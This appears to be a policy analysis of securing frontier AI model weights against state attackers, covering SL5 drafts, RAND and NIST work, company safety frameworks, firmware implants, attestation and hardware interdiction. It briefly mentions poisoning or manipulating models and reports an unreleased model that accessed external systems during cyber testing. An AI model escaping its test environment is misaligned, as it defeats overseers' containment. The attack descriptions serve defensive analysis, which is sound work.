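An attacker can plant text, images or code that corrupts a model trained on it or manipulates a model that reads it. The Task Force also requires companies to screen incoming data for such material, but it concedes that the best available methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and that a real solution depends on research breakthroughs. Since SL5 is meant to stop sophisticated attackers, this requirement is currently a goal rather than a working defence.

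The last is whether anyone can secure long-distance network links against a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If not, companies would have to move large amounts of data between sites on physical media. That would restrict or rule out training one model across several data centres, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. The Task Force suggested, as a speculative idea, carrying the updates between sites once a day for one type of training. A company that has spread its computing power over several regions would have to choose between weaker security and much slower training.

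A longer list in the appendix includes more basic questions that the Task Force has not answered, such as whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

### RAND's data centre for running models

The Task Force's network is for building models and using them in-house. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, covers running them for users. The facility it describes would only do inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. It resembles a data-centre-sized version of the tamper-resistant device that RAND sketched in 2024.

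RAND's design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, hardware devices that let data flow in only one direction, to control the traffic. The facility must still take in questions and send out answers, but the diodes let engineers give each direction its own path and restrict it separately. The design also calls for formal verification of the rules for passing data between parts. From the overall concept down to the circuits, engineers include only the features the facility needs and use mathematical proof for the components that require the most assurance.

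RAND stated that operators can build such a facility today with proven technologies. In 2024 it had called SL5 "currently not possible", but that assessment applied to a whole AI company, with researchers who keep changing their code, training runs across large numbers of chips and customers on the internet. RAND made the problem solvable in 2026 by leaving out most of what makes a frontier company hard to protect. The 2026 facility is purpose-built, with fixed software, few connections and tight limits on physical access.

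RAND acknowledged that these constraints limit the facility's general use, and recommended it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The facility would be a poor fit for a company that updates its models every few weeks for millions of customers.

RAND's claim is also about the parts, not a finished building. RAND recommended that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping, which are early steps in any construction project. Formal verification covers only a chip's design, so it cannot prove that the factory made the chip as designed or that nobody altered it on the way to the customer.

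An inference facility protects weights only after they arrive. The developer has to train the model somewhere else first, and a thief will prefer whichever place is less secure. A company that wanted SL5 protection throughout a model's life would need something like the Task Force's network for training and something like RAND's facility for serving customers, with a secure way to move the weights between them.

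### NIST's groundwork

The US government has begun its own work on AI data centre security. In July 2026 NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) and accepted public comments until 25 September. The administration's AI Action Plan had called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and the draft lays the foundation for future guidelines.

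Guo and Tomlinson compared AI data centres with supercomputers used for scientific simulations, for which NIST already has security guidance, and looked for threats that the guidance does not cover. They organised the subject by the parts of the computing system. The threats they consider include attacks on the small controllers that administrators use to manage servers remotely and on the firmware that starts a server up. They did not specify an attacker's type, nationality or resources when they set out the draft's purpose, so the draft cannot be used to test whether a site would withstand OC5.

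Its scope would rule that out anyway, because Guo and Tomlinson deferred the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a related project, and an OC5 operation can go through any of these. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of gaps in existing standards, is more explicit about the attacker. Its threat model for the largest training sites includes highly capable nation-states and sophisticated insiders.

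### What the companies promise

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with a frontier safety policy. METR, the research organisation that wrote it, proposed such policies in 2023. Under them, the more dangerous a model's abilities, the stronger the protection for its weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current safeguards, called ASL-3. A 2025 version of the policy describes the aim of ASL-3 security as making a model "highly protected against non-state attackers" who try to steal its weights. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working under a state's influence, from the attackers this aim covers.

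The company justified the exclusion by saying it was concerned about many people using an unrestricted model to make weapons. It thought a flaw in the model's safeguards was more likely to allow this than theft, and added that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable for that danger, but it does not address a state that wants the model for itself and needs only one useful insider.

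Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are more demanding. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate research, Anthropic suggests security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but it does not promise to meet that level alone. An earlier version of its policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now argues some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since a company that paused alone might fall behind. Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards that it had yet to match.

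For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic wants to prevent any team, even one backed by "top-tier states", from causing catastrophic harm with stolen weights. The recommended SL4 would be enough only if no leading state made the theft a top priority, which is hard to believe for such a model.

Anthropic is also funding research into stronger security, including a mock-up of a secure research environment. In May 2026, it postponed the first phase of this work from May to September to free people for more immediate improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The Task Force's target date is later than that, so the two views are compatible. But Anthropic expects automated research sooner than the other companies cited here, and it does not expect to have an isolated network ready by then.

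Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which also covers Google DeepMind, uses RAND's levels directly. For models that could give serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. Google concedes that states might want a model with strong hacking abilities, but judges that defenders could adapt and that higher security would slow innovation too much. It recommends SL3 once AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 once a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI.

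Google attached several conditions, emphasising that the whole field must adopt SL4 at that point, not Google alone. It follows RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's lists of measures, so "SL4" at Google need not include every measure RAND lists for that level. Google may also accept a lower level if it considers its security adequate. One possible reason is that its security matches that of similar models elsewhere, so a competitor's weak security could lead Google to do less.

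OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, a model that reaches High triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and kept the 2025 framework as the foundation of those practices (OpenAI, 2026).

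*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its safety controls by August, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company paused its largest planned run of one kind of training and tightened network access across its research systems. The incident did not involve a spy, but it shows that a leading developer's test environment did not reliably separate a model from the outside world, and that separation is the starting point for SL5.

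The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets each company that signs it set its own security goal, but the goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, named no attackers. It promised to protect models at Meta's highest risk level against hacking and theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

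| Organisation and version | Highest security commitment | Attackers named | Attackers excluded | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Maintain or improve ASL-3; fund research into stronger security | Non-state attackers (2025 definition of ASL-3) | Sophisticated insiders and those under a state's influence | SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |
| Google, April 2026 | SL4 for models that fully automate AI research | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, at SL2+ | None by name | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |
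| OpenAI, April 2025, under revision in August 2026 | Security controls at the High threshold | None by type | None by name | None |
| Meta, first framework, February 2025 | Protection as far as feasible and practicable | None | None by name | None |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | A security goal that each company sets | Non-state attackers, insiders, others the company expects | None by name | None |

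None of the five commits a company to SL5 or aims to stop a top-priority operation by a leading intelligence agency. Both companies that cite SL4 make it depend on what the rest of the industry does.

### Where the companies are now

Public estimates of AI companies' current security are rough. The SL5 Task Force stated that current best practices at frontier AI organisations do not reach SL5. In its study of how to protect research ideas, RAND judged that the measures at its lower levels resemble good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". That suggests most frontier developers are somewhere in the lower part of the scale, but RAND did not assess individual companies or say exactly where the lower levels end.

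In a 2025 talk, *Security*, the Task Force's Lisa Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to increasingly confine them to data centres. The Task Force's draft would not allow protected weights on any laptop outside a Weight Enclave.

The companies describe their own security cautiously. Google wrote that its overall security may often exceed the levels it recommends, but did not say what level it meets. Anthropic said it hoped its measures would keep its models highly protected against most theft attempts, but that it could not guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

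## Implants in firmware

A server has many chips besides its main processor that run their own firmware, including those in its hard drives, network cards, graphics processors and the controller that administrators use to manage it remotely. The operating system depends on these chips but has few ways to check them, so an intruder who alters their firmware can stay in the machine after its owner erases its drives.

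Such an implant gives the thief time, a hidden place to store passwords and keys, and a way back in after the defenders have cleaned up. The thief still has to reach the weights and get terabytes of data out of the building.

### Rewritten hard drives

The two modules that Kaspersky recovered from Equation Group malware replaced a drive's firmware with the attackers' version. They also gave the group's other programs access to a hidden area of the disk. Kaspersky concluded that the implant would survive formatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system. By 2013 the group had expanded its targets beyond the four makes in the ANT catalogue to include Hitachi, Toshiba, Micron and several smaller brands, including OCZ and Corsair.

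Ordinary scanning missed the implant because a virus scanner runs on the main processor and reads the drive through the drive's own firmware, which can hide data if it has been altered. Kaspersky explained in a post for general readers that a drive also relies on its existing firmware to carry out any request to inspect or replace that firmware, so the computer can do neither reliably. The company thought it easier and cheaper to throw a suspect drive away.

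GrayFish, the group's newest platform, left little for a scanner to find outside the firmware. It took control as Windows started, stored its encrypted modules in the registry (the Windows settings database) and put no malicious program files on the disk. It destroyed itself if an error occurred while it was loading.

The evidence that the group could rewrite drives is grade three. It is less certain what the rewritten firmware did. Kaspersky (2015) claimed "ultimate persistence and invisibility" in a press release heading, but its post for general readers said that the functions of the altered firmware were unknown and that it could only "theoretically" reinfect a fresh operating system. The ANT catalogue's sheet for a drive implant called IRATEMONK describes the implant returning at startup, so the claim of persistence has grade one support.

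The digital rights group EFF noted that Reuters had quoted an anonymous former NSA employee who attributed the malware to the agency, a more direct claim about who wrote it than the resemblances between files.

The group first installed a small program to confirm that it had the right target. It apparently kept the drive modules, which Kaspersky rarely found, for the most valuable targets. Cost is a likely reason. Each drive model needs its own replacement firmware, which Kaspersky estimated would take months of work and millions of dollars to develop. Kaspersky concluded that the technique could not spread widely and that ordinary people had little to fear.

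That is much less reassuring for an AI company. A few million dollars is under one percent of RAND's $1 billion ceiling for an OC5 operation, and the weights of a leading model would be the sort of target for which an agency saves its rarest tools. Data centres also tend to buy the same drive in large numbers, so an attacker who rewrote that drive's firmware could use it across a whole site.

### Servers, firewalls and Macs

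The ANT catalogue's other targets included Juniper firewalls, network equipment from Cisco and Huawei, and Dell products, according to the security news site Security Affairs. The site also reported that the ANT unit could infect the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer. Illinois Public Media reported that one product, IRONCHEF, put software on a computer's motherboard. It also quoted Der Spiegel on break-ins to the professional routers and firewalls that internet and mobile phone operators use. Appelbaum and colleagues contrasted the targeting of Juniper firewalls with the company's advertising, which called them "ideal" for protecting large companies and computing centres.

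The catalogue's developers called the aim "persistence". A passage from Der Spiegel that Boing Boing (2013) reproduced describes an implant that loads new spyware onto an infected computer after the owner erases the disk and installs a new operating system. Owners rarely run antivirus software on a firewall or router, so an implant there is even less likely to be detected.

These entries are grade one, though the Shadow Brokers' firewall tools lend some outside support to the firewall entries.

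The CIA had similar tools for Apple computers. In March 2017 WikiLeaks published, under the name Dark Matter, CIA manuals for implants in the firmware that starts a Mac. These implants were also meant to survive a reinstalled operating system. Another manual, from 2012, describes altered firmware in an Apple network adapter that let an operator get past a Mac's firmware password. Apple said its preliminary assessment showed that it had already fixed the Mac flaws in every model launched after 2013. The manuals are also grade one, though somewhat stronger than a catalogue because they were written for the people who would use the tools.

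### Auditing the source code

From SL4 up, RAND wants all hardware on the developer's devices to pass a source-code audit. The maker gives reviewers its firmware's human-readable code to search for flaws and hidden functions. Someone then has to show that the delivered device runs that code, for example by rebuilding the firmware from the source and comparing the result with what is on the chip. RAND requires that the hardware be "validated as secure" but does not describe this comparison.

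The omission matters because the Equation Group rewrote the firmware on drives after they had left the manufacturer. Even a flawless audit of the manufacturer's code would not have detected those changes. A firmware audit also does not cover the underlying circuits, which may do things that the code does not show.

An audit could still have helped if it had revealed that the drives accepted firmware from someone other than the maker. But the attackers had probably studied the same code. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Kaspersky's Costin Raiu said that writing such an implant required the makers' proprietary source code, not just public information. An auditor may therefore be looking for flaws that an agency has already had years to find.

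RAND called network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap". Gaps there are serious because a GPU holds the weights while the model runs and a network card handles whatever enters or leaves the machine. RAND also found that researchers kept reporting serious flaws in GPU drivers, the software a computer uses to control the chip, and that no public programmes paid people to find them. One flaw published in January 2024, LeftoverLocals, let a malicious program read data that another program had left in a GPU's memory, possibly including model weights.

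Update deadlines also make firmware harder to audit. RAND's SL3 measures, which SL4 and SL5 include, require companies to install critical security updates on production systems within seven days, and RAND applied this rule to firmware. An auditor would therefore have a week to review each urgent change. If the review took longer, the company would have to run either unaudited code or code with a known flaw.

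### Comparison with a clean copy

SL3 also introduces the "gold image", a protected reference copy of all software that matters to the security of the weights. The security team computes a short fingerprint of this copy, called a hash, and frequently compares it with the hash of the software in use. Any difference means someone has changed the software, maliciously or by mistake.

The comparison assumes that the reference copy was clean and that the machine reports its contents accurately. A drive with rewritten firmware can supply the original file to the checking program and something else at startup. RAND's version also covers only software. A company could extend it to firmware by reading the chips with separate equipment, but it would have to do so for every type of component. RAND's weekly device inspections at SL5 would also miss altered code on an original chip, because they look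 for physical tampering and the altered code leaves no sign of it.

### Secure boot and the root of trust

Secure boot checks the software as the machine starts. Each piece of startup code verifies the maker's digital signature on the next piece before running it, and stops if the signature is wrong. No earlier code can check the first piece, so it has to be stored where an intruder cannot change it. It therefore belongs to a root of trust, which is code and keys fixed in the hardware during manufacture.

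RAND lists devices with a root of trust at SL1, its lowest level, so they are ordinary equipment today. If a server's hardware verifies the BIOS before running it, a BIOS implant would fail the check. A drive with rewritten firmware would keep its implant, but the main processor should refuse to run any altered startup code from the drive.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for a separate root of trust in each accelerator. The chip should accept only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, even if an attacker has full control of the host computer. The Task Force considers this essential because the firmware runs all the chip's other protections, so anyone who can change the firmware can turn them off.

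A signature shows only who approved a piece of code. The core modules of EquationDrug, the Equation Group's older platform, had no trusted signature, so they could not run directly on modern versions of Windows. The group's newer platform, GrayFish, got past signature checks by exploiting a flaw in a legitimate, signed driver from a CD-copying program. Researchers had discovered the flaw in 2009, but the driver's signature was still valid when Kaspersky published its report in 2015.

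An attacker can also steal the signing keys. RAND treats the theft of such secrets as a separate attack vector, with Windows, Intel and Cisco as examples, and thought that only very well-resourced attackers, which would include OC5, could manage it. According to RAND, attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys to make malware look legitimate. Sometimes the maker itself distributes the malicious code. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the operating system of some of its firewalls, where the code had been since August 2012. A valid signature on that software would have confirmed only that it came from Juniper.

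Finally, the checking code can have flaws. In January 2024, researchers disclosed a set of flaws called PixieFail in widely shared startup firmware. RAND noted that each manufacturer had to issue its own fix, and that the flaws became public before all of them had.

Server management controllers have had similar problems. They can restart a machine or replace its software even when the operating system is off, which makes them valuable to an intruder. RAND cited firmware flaws, discovered through a breach at the hardware maker Gigabyte, that put millions of servers at risk. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in AMI's widely used management firmware to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In September 2025, the security company Binarly reported that altered firmware could pass the signature check on some Supermicro controllers, in one case despite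 an earlier fix.

### Attestation

Secure boot protects a machine from the inside. Attestation lets another machine check the result from outside, before it sends anything secret. In the Task Force's design it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each accelerator a unique secret key, for example by burning it into the chip.
2. As the accelerator starts, it records a measurement of its firmware.
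3. It signs the measurements with a key that the host computer cannot read.
4. The other machine verifies the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved firmware.
5. If they match, it sends the data. Accelerators working together check each other in the same way.

Checking firmware measurements against a list approved by the AI company could catch some attacks that secure boot would allow. Suppose an agency steals a manufacturer's signing key and uses it to sign a malicious firmware update. The chip would accept the update, but the update's measurements would not be on the company's list. This protection depends on the company reviewing each version before adding it, since a list that automatically includes every new release would admit the malicious one too.

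The proof depends on things the company cannot see. The manufacturer must have kept no usable copy of the chip's secret key, and the part of the chip that takes the measurements must report them accurately. The Task Force warns that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection. Approved firmware may also contain an undiscovered flaw that would let an intruder take over after startup without changing the measurements. The Task Force asks for continuous attestation and tamper-evident logs, but these would help only if the intrusion changes something the chip measures.

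Components that do not attest are a more immediate problem. The draft sets detailed requirements for accelerators but leaves startup checks on other components to existing rules and each company's policies. The US rules it cites, for national security systems, require these checks only on components "that support" them. A drive or network card without the feature is exempt, even though the Equation Group targeted drives and the CIA targeted a network adapter.

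The Task Force wants samples of new accelerators tested to confirm that they produce valid proofs, keep the host out of protected memory and reject unsigned firmware. These tests would expose a missing or broken feature. They are much less likely to expose a hidden function in a chip that passes all three, particularly if only a few chips in the shipment have it.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights even if the defences described so far fail to keep out or detect an implant. The weights are readable only inside the processor's protected area, so an implant in a drive, a network card or the host's firmware would handle only encrypted data.

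Under RAND's conditions, the key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the protected area and never leave it. Only audited, signed code may run there, and it may output nothing except the model's response. The area must also withstand physical attack.

The Task Force describes "composition attacks", in which a compromised host combines individually approved operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. It suggests having the firmware enforce an approved order of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code that someone has verified as a whole. The draft leaves open whether either approach can work for training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals. Running a finished model is probably the easiest case, because the same operations repeat.

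Commercial accelerators fall short of the draft mainly because NVIDIA's chips depend on the host's main processor and vendors do not defend against physical attack. TEE.fail, academic work from October 2025, shows why both points matter. It used physical access to current Intel and AMD servers to extract secrets from the protected areas, in some cases including keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key can produce a valid proof for a machine that has no protection. This also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope. That may be a fair limit for a cloud customer worried about other customers, but OC5 includes physical operations and people working inside the building, so an SL5 site cannot accept that limit without relying heavily on guards and tamper-proof enclosures.

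### The 2013 tools against these defences

The table assumes an implant like those in the leaks, with no stolen signing key and no alteration of the chip itself.

| Defence | Against a rewritten drive | Against an altered server BIOS | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold image of software | Would probably miss it | Would probably miss it | Yes |
| Source-code audit | Might find the weakness beforehand, but not the implant | Same | Largely missing for GPUs and network cards |
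| Secure boot with a hardware root of trust | Should block altered startup code; implant stays in the drive | Should block it | Yes, with recurring flaws |
| Attestation | Detects it only if the drive attests | Should detect it | For some components |
| Current confidential computing | Should keep the weights unreadable to it | Should keep the weights unreadable to it | Yes, but without protection from physical attack |
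| Accelerators that meet the SL5 draft | Should keep the weights unreadable to it | Same, even if the whole host is compromised | Not by the Task Force's account in March 2026 |

The servers and drives of 2008 to 2013 were easier targets than good equipment is today. A company that insisted on signed firmware and hardware-based secure boot would probably stop the leaked tools in their original form, and it could do this without waiting for new accelerators. Drives deserve particular attention because a company can require signed firmware from its suppliers even where the SL5 draft does not.

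However, an agency that could rewrite drive firmware in 2013 has had more than a decade to adapt, and GrayFish shows that its developers had already learned to work around signature checks. The most promising defence against such an attacker is an accelerator that trusts nothing else in the server. Most of the leaked firmware implants would then pose little threat to the secrecy of the weights, but that secrecy would depend on the accelerator's manufacturer, its signing keys and the physical chip.

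## Hardware altered on its way to the customer

An accelerator that trusts nothing else in the server must still arrive unaltered from the factory. It passes through warehouses, freight companies and often customs, where someone with a few hours' access may be able to change it. The NSA was altering network equipment in transit by 2010.

### An NSA manager's account

The main evidence for interdiction is a 2010 item from an internal NSA newsletter, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (SIGINT is signals intelligence), written by the head of the agency's Access and Target Development office. It describes how the NSA intercepted servers, routers and other network devices on their way to its targets and diverted them to a secret location. There, staff from Tailored Access Operations, the agency's hacking unit, installed "beacon implants", which contact the agency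 from inside the customer's network, then repackaged the devices and sent them on. Other US intelligence agencies helped. Photographs show staff opening a package and a "load station" where they put in a beacon.

The journalist Glenn Greenwald published a short version in his book *No Place to Hide* in May 2014. Der Spiegel published a more complete one in January 2015 (Schneier, 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*). The longer text names a customer, the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which wanted the devices for its internet backbone.

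Several months after the NSA altered the Syrian equipment, a beacon made contact. The agency used it to break further into the device and survey the network, and discovered that the Syrian mobile phone network, which it had never got into before, ran over the same backbone. It then began automatically collecting billing records that showed who was calling whom and from where. This access also gave it records from other mobile networks in the region and, through a switch, the content of calls.

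This is grade two evidence, from the agency's own account of an operation. The manager was advertising the team's work and called such operations among the hacking unit's most productive. But the account is specific about the customer and the results, and the photographs support its description of the method.

If the beacon first made contact after months, a brief check of the device's network traffic on arrival would probably have found nothing. One beacon was enough to open up the network, so an agency need not alter much of a shipment. An SL5 site would at least deny such a beacon an internet connection, but that would not stop implants with their own radios.

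Network Computing's *NSA Allegedly Installs Backdoors On US Network Devices* (2014) quotes Greenwald as writing that the NSA repackaged devices "with a factory seal". If he is right, buyers cannot rely on an intact seal to show that a device has not been altered. The newsletter text mentions only repackaging, so the detail about the seal rests on his account.

### Cisco's protest and its decoy addresses

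The newsletter text does not name a manufacturer, but Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) identifies the device in the photograph as a Cisco router. On 15 May 2014, two days after Greenwald's book came out, Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, protested in a letter to President Obama. He wrote that customers trusted Cisco to deliver sound products to their doorsteps, and asked for new "rules of the road" that would serve both national security and global commerce (quoted in Scuiletti, 2014, *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*).

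In *Customer Recommendations*, published the next day, Cisco denied working with any government to weaken its products. It had found no specific products, interdiction techniques or new vulnerabilities in the published material, so it had nothing to fix. It listed its existing protections, including real-time shipment tracking, tamper-resistant packaging, anti-counterfeiting chips and a permanent identity assigned to each device during testing. Most of these help a customer confirm that a device is genuine, but the devices that the NSA altered were genuine ones with something added. Cisco also advised customers to monitor their network traffic for anything unexpected, which is sensible because a beacon must eventually transmit.

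In March 2015 Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, said the company would ship equipment for its most worried customers to addresses unconnected to them, according to The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015). An agency that could not tell which box was going to its target would have to intercept all of them. Some customers avoided the carriers by collecting their equipment from a distributor.

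Stewart did not promise that any of this would work. He conceded in CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* that Cisco loses control of a device once a carrier has it, and that a patient, capable team becomes more likely to succeed at least once. Cisco had also examined its routers for spy chips and found none, but this was only mildly reassuring because it did not know what an NSA implant would look like.

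A decoy address suits a customer buying a few routers. An order for thousands of accelerators is much harder to disguise, because few companies place such orders and the equipment has to go to a building with enough power to run it. Having the customer collect the equipment is more promising for an AI company, which can afford to send its own guards with the trucks.

### Trackers in AI servers

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers containing NVIDIA and AMD chips (full story carried by The Citizen as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*). Two people with direct knowledge described the tactic, and five others in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro.

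The trackers were meant to detect servers being diverted in violation of export controls, not to spy on the buyer. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation. Nusca (2025) pointed out in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* that the method is old. In a 1985 case that Reuters found in a court decision, customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a Hughes Aircraft crate at a Houston airport and installed a tracker. Reuters did not report that any tracker had read data from a server or changed how a chip worked.

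The story still matters for interdiction because, if it is accurate, someone opened AI servers on their way to a customer and left trackers inside, perhaps without the manufacturer knowing. Most of the trackers were in the packaging, but in one 2024 shipment of Dell servers some were inside the machines. Reuters's sources in the trade did not know who had installed them or where on the route. Dell was not aware of any government programme to track its shipments, and one source said agents sometimes install trackers without the company's knowledge.

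People who searched for the trackers found some of them. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly inspected diverted servers, and another person had seen pictures of resellers removing trackers. In a US criminal case that month, investigators quoted a message telling one defendant to look carefully for a tracker on servers containing NVIDIA chips. Nobody outside the authorities knows how many trackers the resellers missed. Some were the size of a smartphone, which makes them much easier to find than a small change to a circuit board.

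### China's questions to NVIDIA

A buyer may also suspect the manufacturer. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less advanced AI chip that the company sells in China. According to TRT World, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote shutdown technology in NVIDIA's products.

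NVIDIA denied that its chips have any backdoor that would give someone remote access or control, according to Fortune (2025). It also argued, in its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips should not have such features. The White House and both houses of Congress had suggested requiring location verification in American chips, but these proposals are not evidence that the chips already have it.

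A customer cannot settle such a dispute from the two sides' statements. The regulator demanded supporting documents, but documents can only describe the design, and a buyer needs to know what is in the delivered chip. *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that by 12 August the Chinese authorities had discouraged a range of the country's firms from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. A frontier AI company that distrusted its chip supplier would have few alternatives.

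### Trusted suppliers

RAND's hardware recommendations become stricter with each level. At SL3, a company buys devices from reputable, independent makers and avoids those accused of espionage. At SL5, RAND suggests that any hardware the company does not develop itself come from providers that are continuously vetted and appear on a short list from the national security community. It is unclear how far the company can trust the agencies that write this list.

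A short list of suppliers reduces the risk from a dishonest or careless supplier. It offers no protection against interdiction, in which an attacker alters equipment after it leaves the supplier, as the NSA did with the Syrian equipment.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* asks for an inventory of all suppliers, ranked by how critical they are, whereas NIST's original control covers only direct suppliers. The standard also asks companies to pass security terms down to subcontractors and to investigate suppliers four or five steps removed. According to a Yahoo News report cited by RAND, the Stuxnet operation took an indirect route, attacking five vendors before it reached its target. An inventory helps a company decide which deliveries to protect, but it doesn't show whether someone has tampered with one.

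The draft also calls for diverse sourcing where the market allows it. This can make theft harder or easier, depending on how the components are arranged. Suppose an agency has an independent 10 percent chance of having compromised each supplier. If traffic between two sites passes through two encryption devices from different makers, one after the other, the agency must have compromised both makers, and the chance falls to 1 percent. If the company buys accelerators from two makers and loads the weights onto both kinds, one compromised maker is enough, and the chance rises to 19 percent.

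The Task Force requires the first arrangement for links between sites. For accelerators, a second supplier mainly protects the company against shortages, or against losing all its machines to one fault, but it could make the weights easier to steal.

### Inspection and the limits of sampling

The weekly inspections that RAND wants at SL5 have a good chance of revealing a physical change made since the last inspection. But an implant that arrived with the machine will look the same every week, so comparing one inspection with the next won't reveal it.

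The Task Force therefore asks for physical inspection of critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards. It suggests X-ray imaging, materials analysis and electrical tests. An X-ray can reveal an extra component that is invisible from outside, but only to someone who knows what the image should look like. Cisco had no description of the implant, but a buyer can partly get around that problem by comparing each device with the maker's design or with a unit that has never left the maker's control. Altered firmware would not show up on an X-ray and needs the checks described earlier.

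The draft does not specify which components count as critical or how many of each to inspect. It calls for testing "a sample" of accelerators before acceptance but does not give a sample size.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 accelerators, including 10 altered ones, and inspects 100 at random. Each altered accelerator has a 99 percent chance of escaping inspection. The chance that all 10 escape is about 0.99^10, or 90 percent, so the company finds at least one only about 10 percent of the time. The table shows how this changes with the sample size and the number of altered units, assuming that inspectors recognise every altered unit they examine.

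| Accelerators inspected, of 10,000 | Chance of finding at least one if 1 is bad | If 10 are bad | If 500 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% | More than 99% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 2,600 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Sampling works well for a widespread fault, such as a design error or a bad production run that affects one chip in twenty, but badly for targeted tampering, where an agency may have altered only a few units. Real inspectors would also do worse than the figures in the table. If they recognised an altered accelerator only half the time, the 10 percent chance would fall to about 5 percent.

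The Task Force's acceptance test checks whether the accelerator's security features work. It doesn't search for implants, and the features may work well even in an altered accelerator, which is another reason the test is better suited to finding general faults. It is still worth doing, since a feature that fails across a whole product line would endanger every machine on the site.

### Tamper protection and a level that does not exist

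Equipment that reacts to tampering would make inspection easier. The Task Force wants the accelerators in Weight Enclaves to protect every part that handles unencrypted data, not just the root of trust. The accelerators should detect tampering and may respond by erasing sensitive data. An accelerator in transit has no weights to erase, so it would be more useful to destroy the key that the chip needs for attestation. The company would then discover the problem when the chip could not prove its identity.

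The draft lets each organisation choose the mechanism. It calls for chip makers to use anti-tamper technology during design, manufacturing and integration, but does not single out delivery, the stage that matters most for interdiction. NIST lists delivery as a separate stage in its discussion of the same control.

RAND is more specific about the enclosure for its proposed weight-holding device, but it asks for level 6 of FIPS 140-3, a standard with only four levels, so no enclosure can be tested against the requirement as written. RAND may have meant level 4, or something stronger than the standard provides for.

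Even if the number were corrected, someone would still have to decide how FIPS 140-3 applies to RAND's device. The standard sets requirements for cryptographic modules, which protect keys and carry out encryption. RAND's device would have to hold and run an entire AI model, and many such devices would have to work together.

The mistake is small and does not undermine RAND's case for a tamper-resistant enclosure, but it suggests that readers should not treat the figures in the SL5 benchmark as engineering specifications. RAND describes the benchmarks as a rough calibration tool and says they are not a standard. Its requirement for eight independent security layers, twice the number at SL4, is best read as a call for much more redundancy. A company that wants to buy or certify an enclosure needs a more exact requirement than RAND provides.

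### What would hold

The strongest defence against the method in the newsletter is for the buyer's own staff to seal the equipment at the factory, travel with it, unpack it and stay with it until it is in the rack. The NSA needed to divert a package, work on it unobserved and return it without the customer noticing, and an escort gives an agency much less opportunity to do this. None of the Task Force's supply chain controls specifically requires an escort, so the draft should probably add that requirement for hardware that will handle weights.

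Even escorted shipments can have gaps in custody. Chips, circuit boards and finished servers often come from different factories, and each journey between them needs the same protection. Most advanced accelerators come from Asia, so those bound for an American or European data centre cross a border, where customs officers can lawfully take a crate away from its escort. In the Houston case, officers intercepted a crate under a search warrant and put a tracker in it. An escort would at least know when it had lost sight of the equipment, and the buyer could then inspect or reject that shipment.

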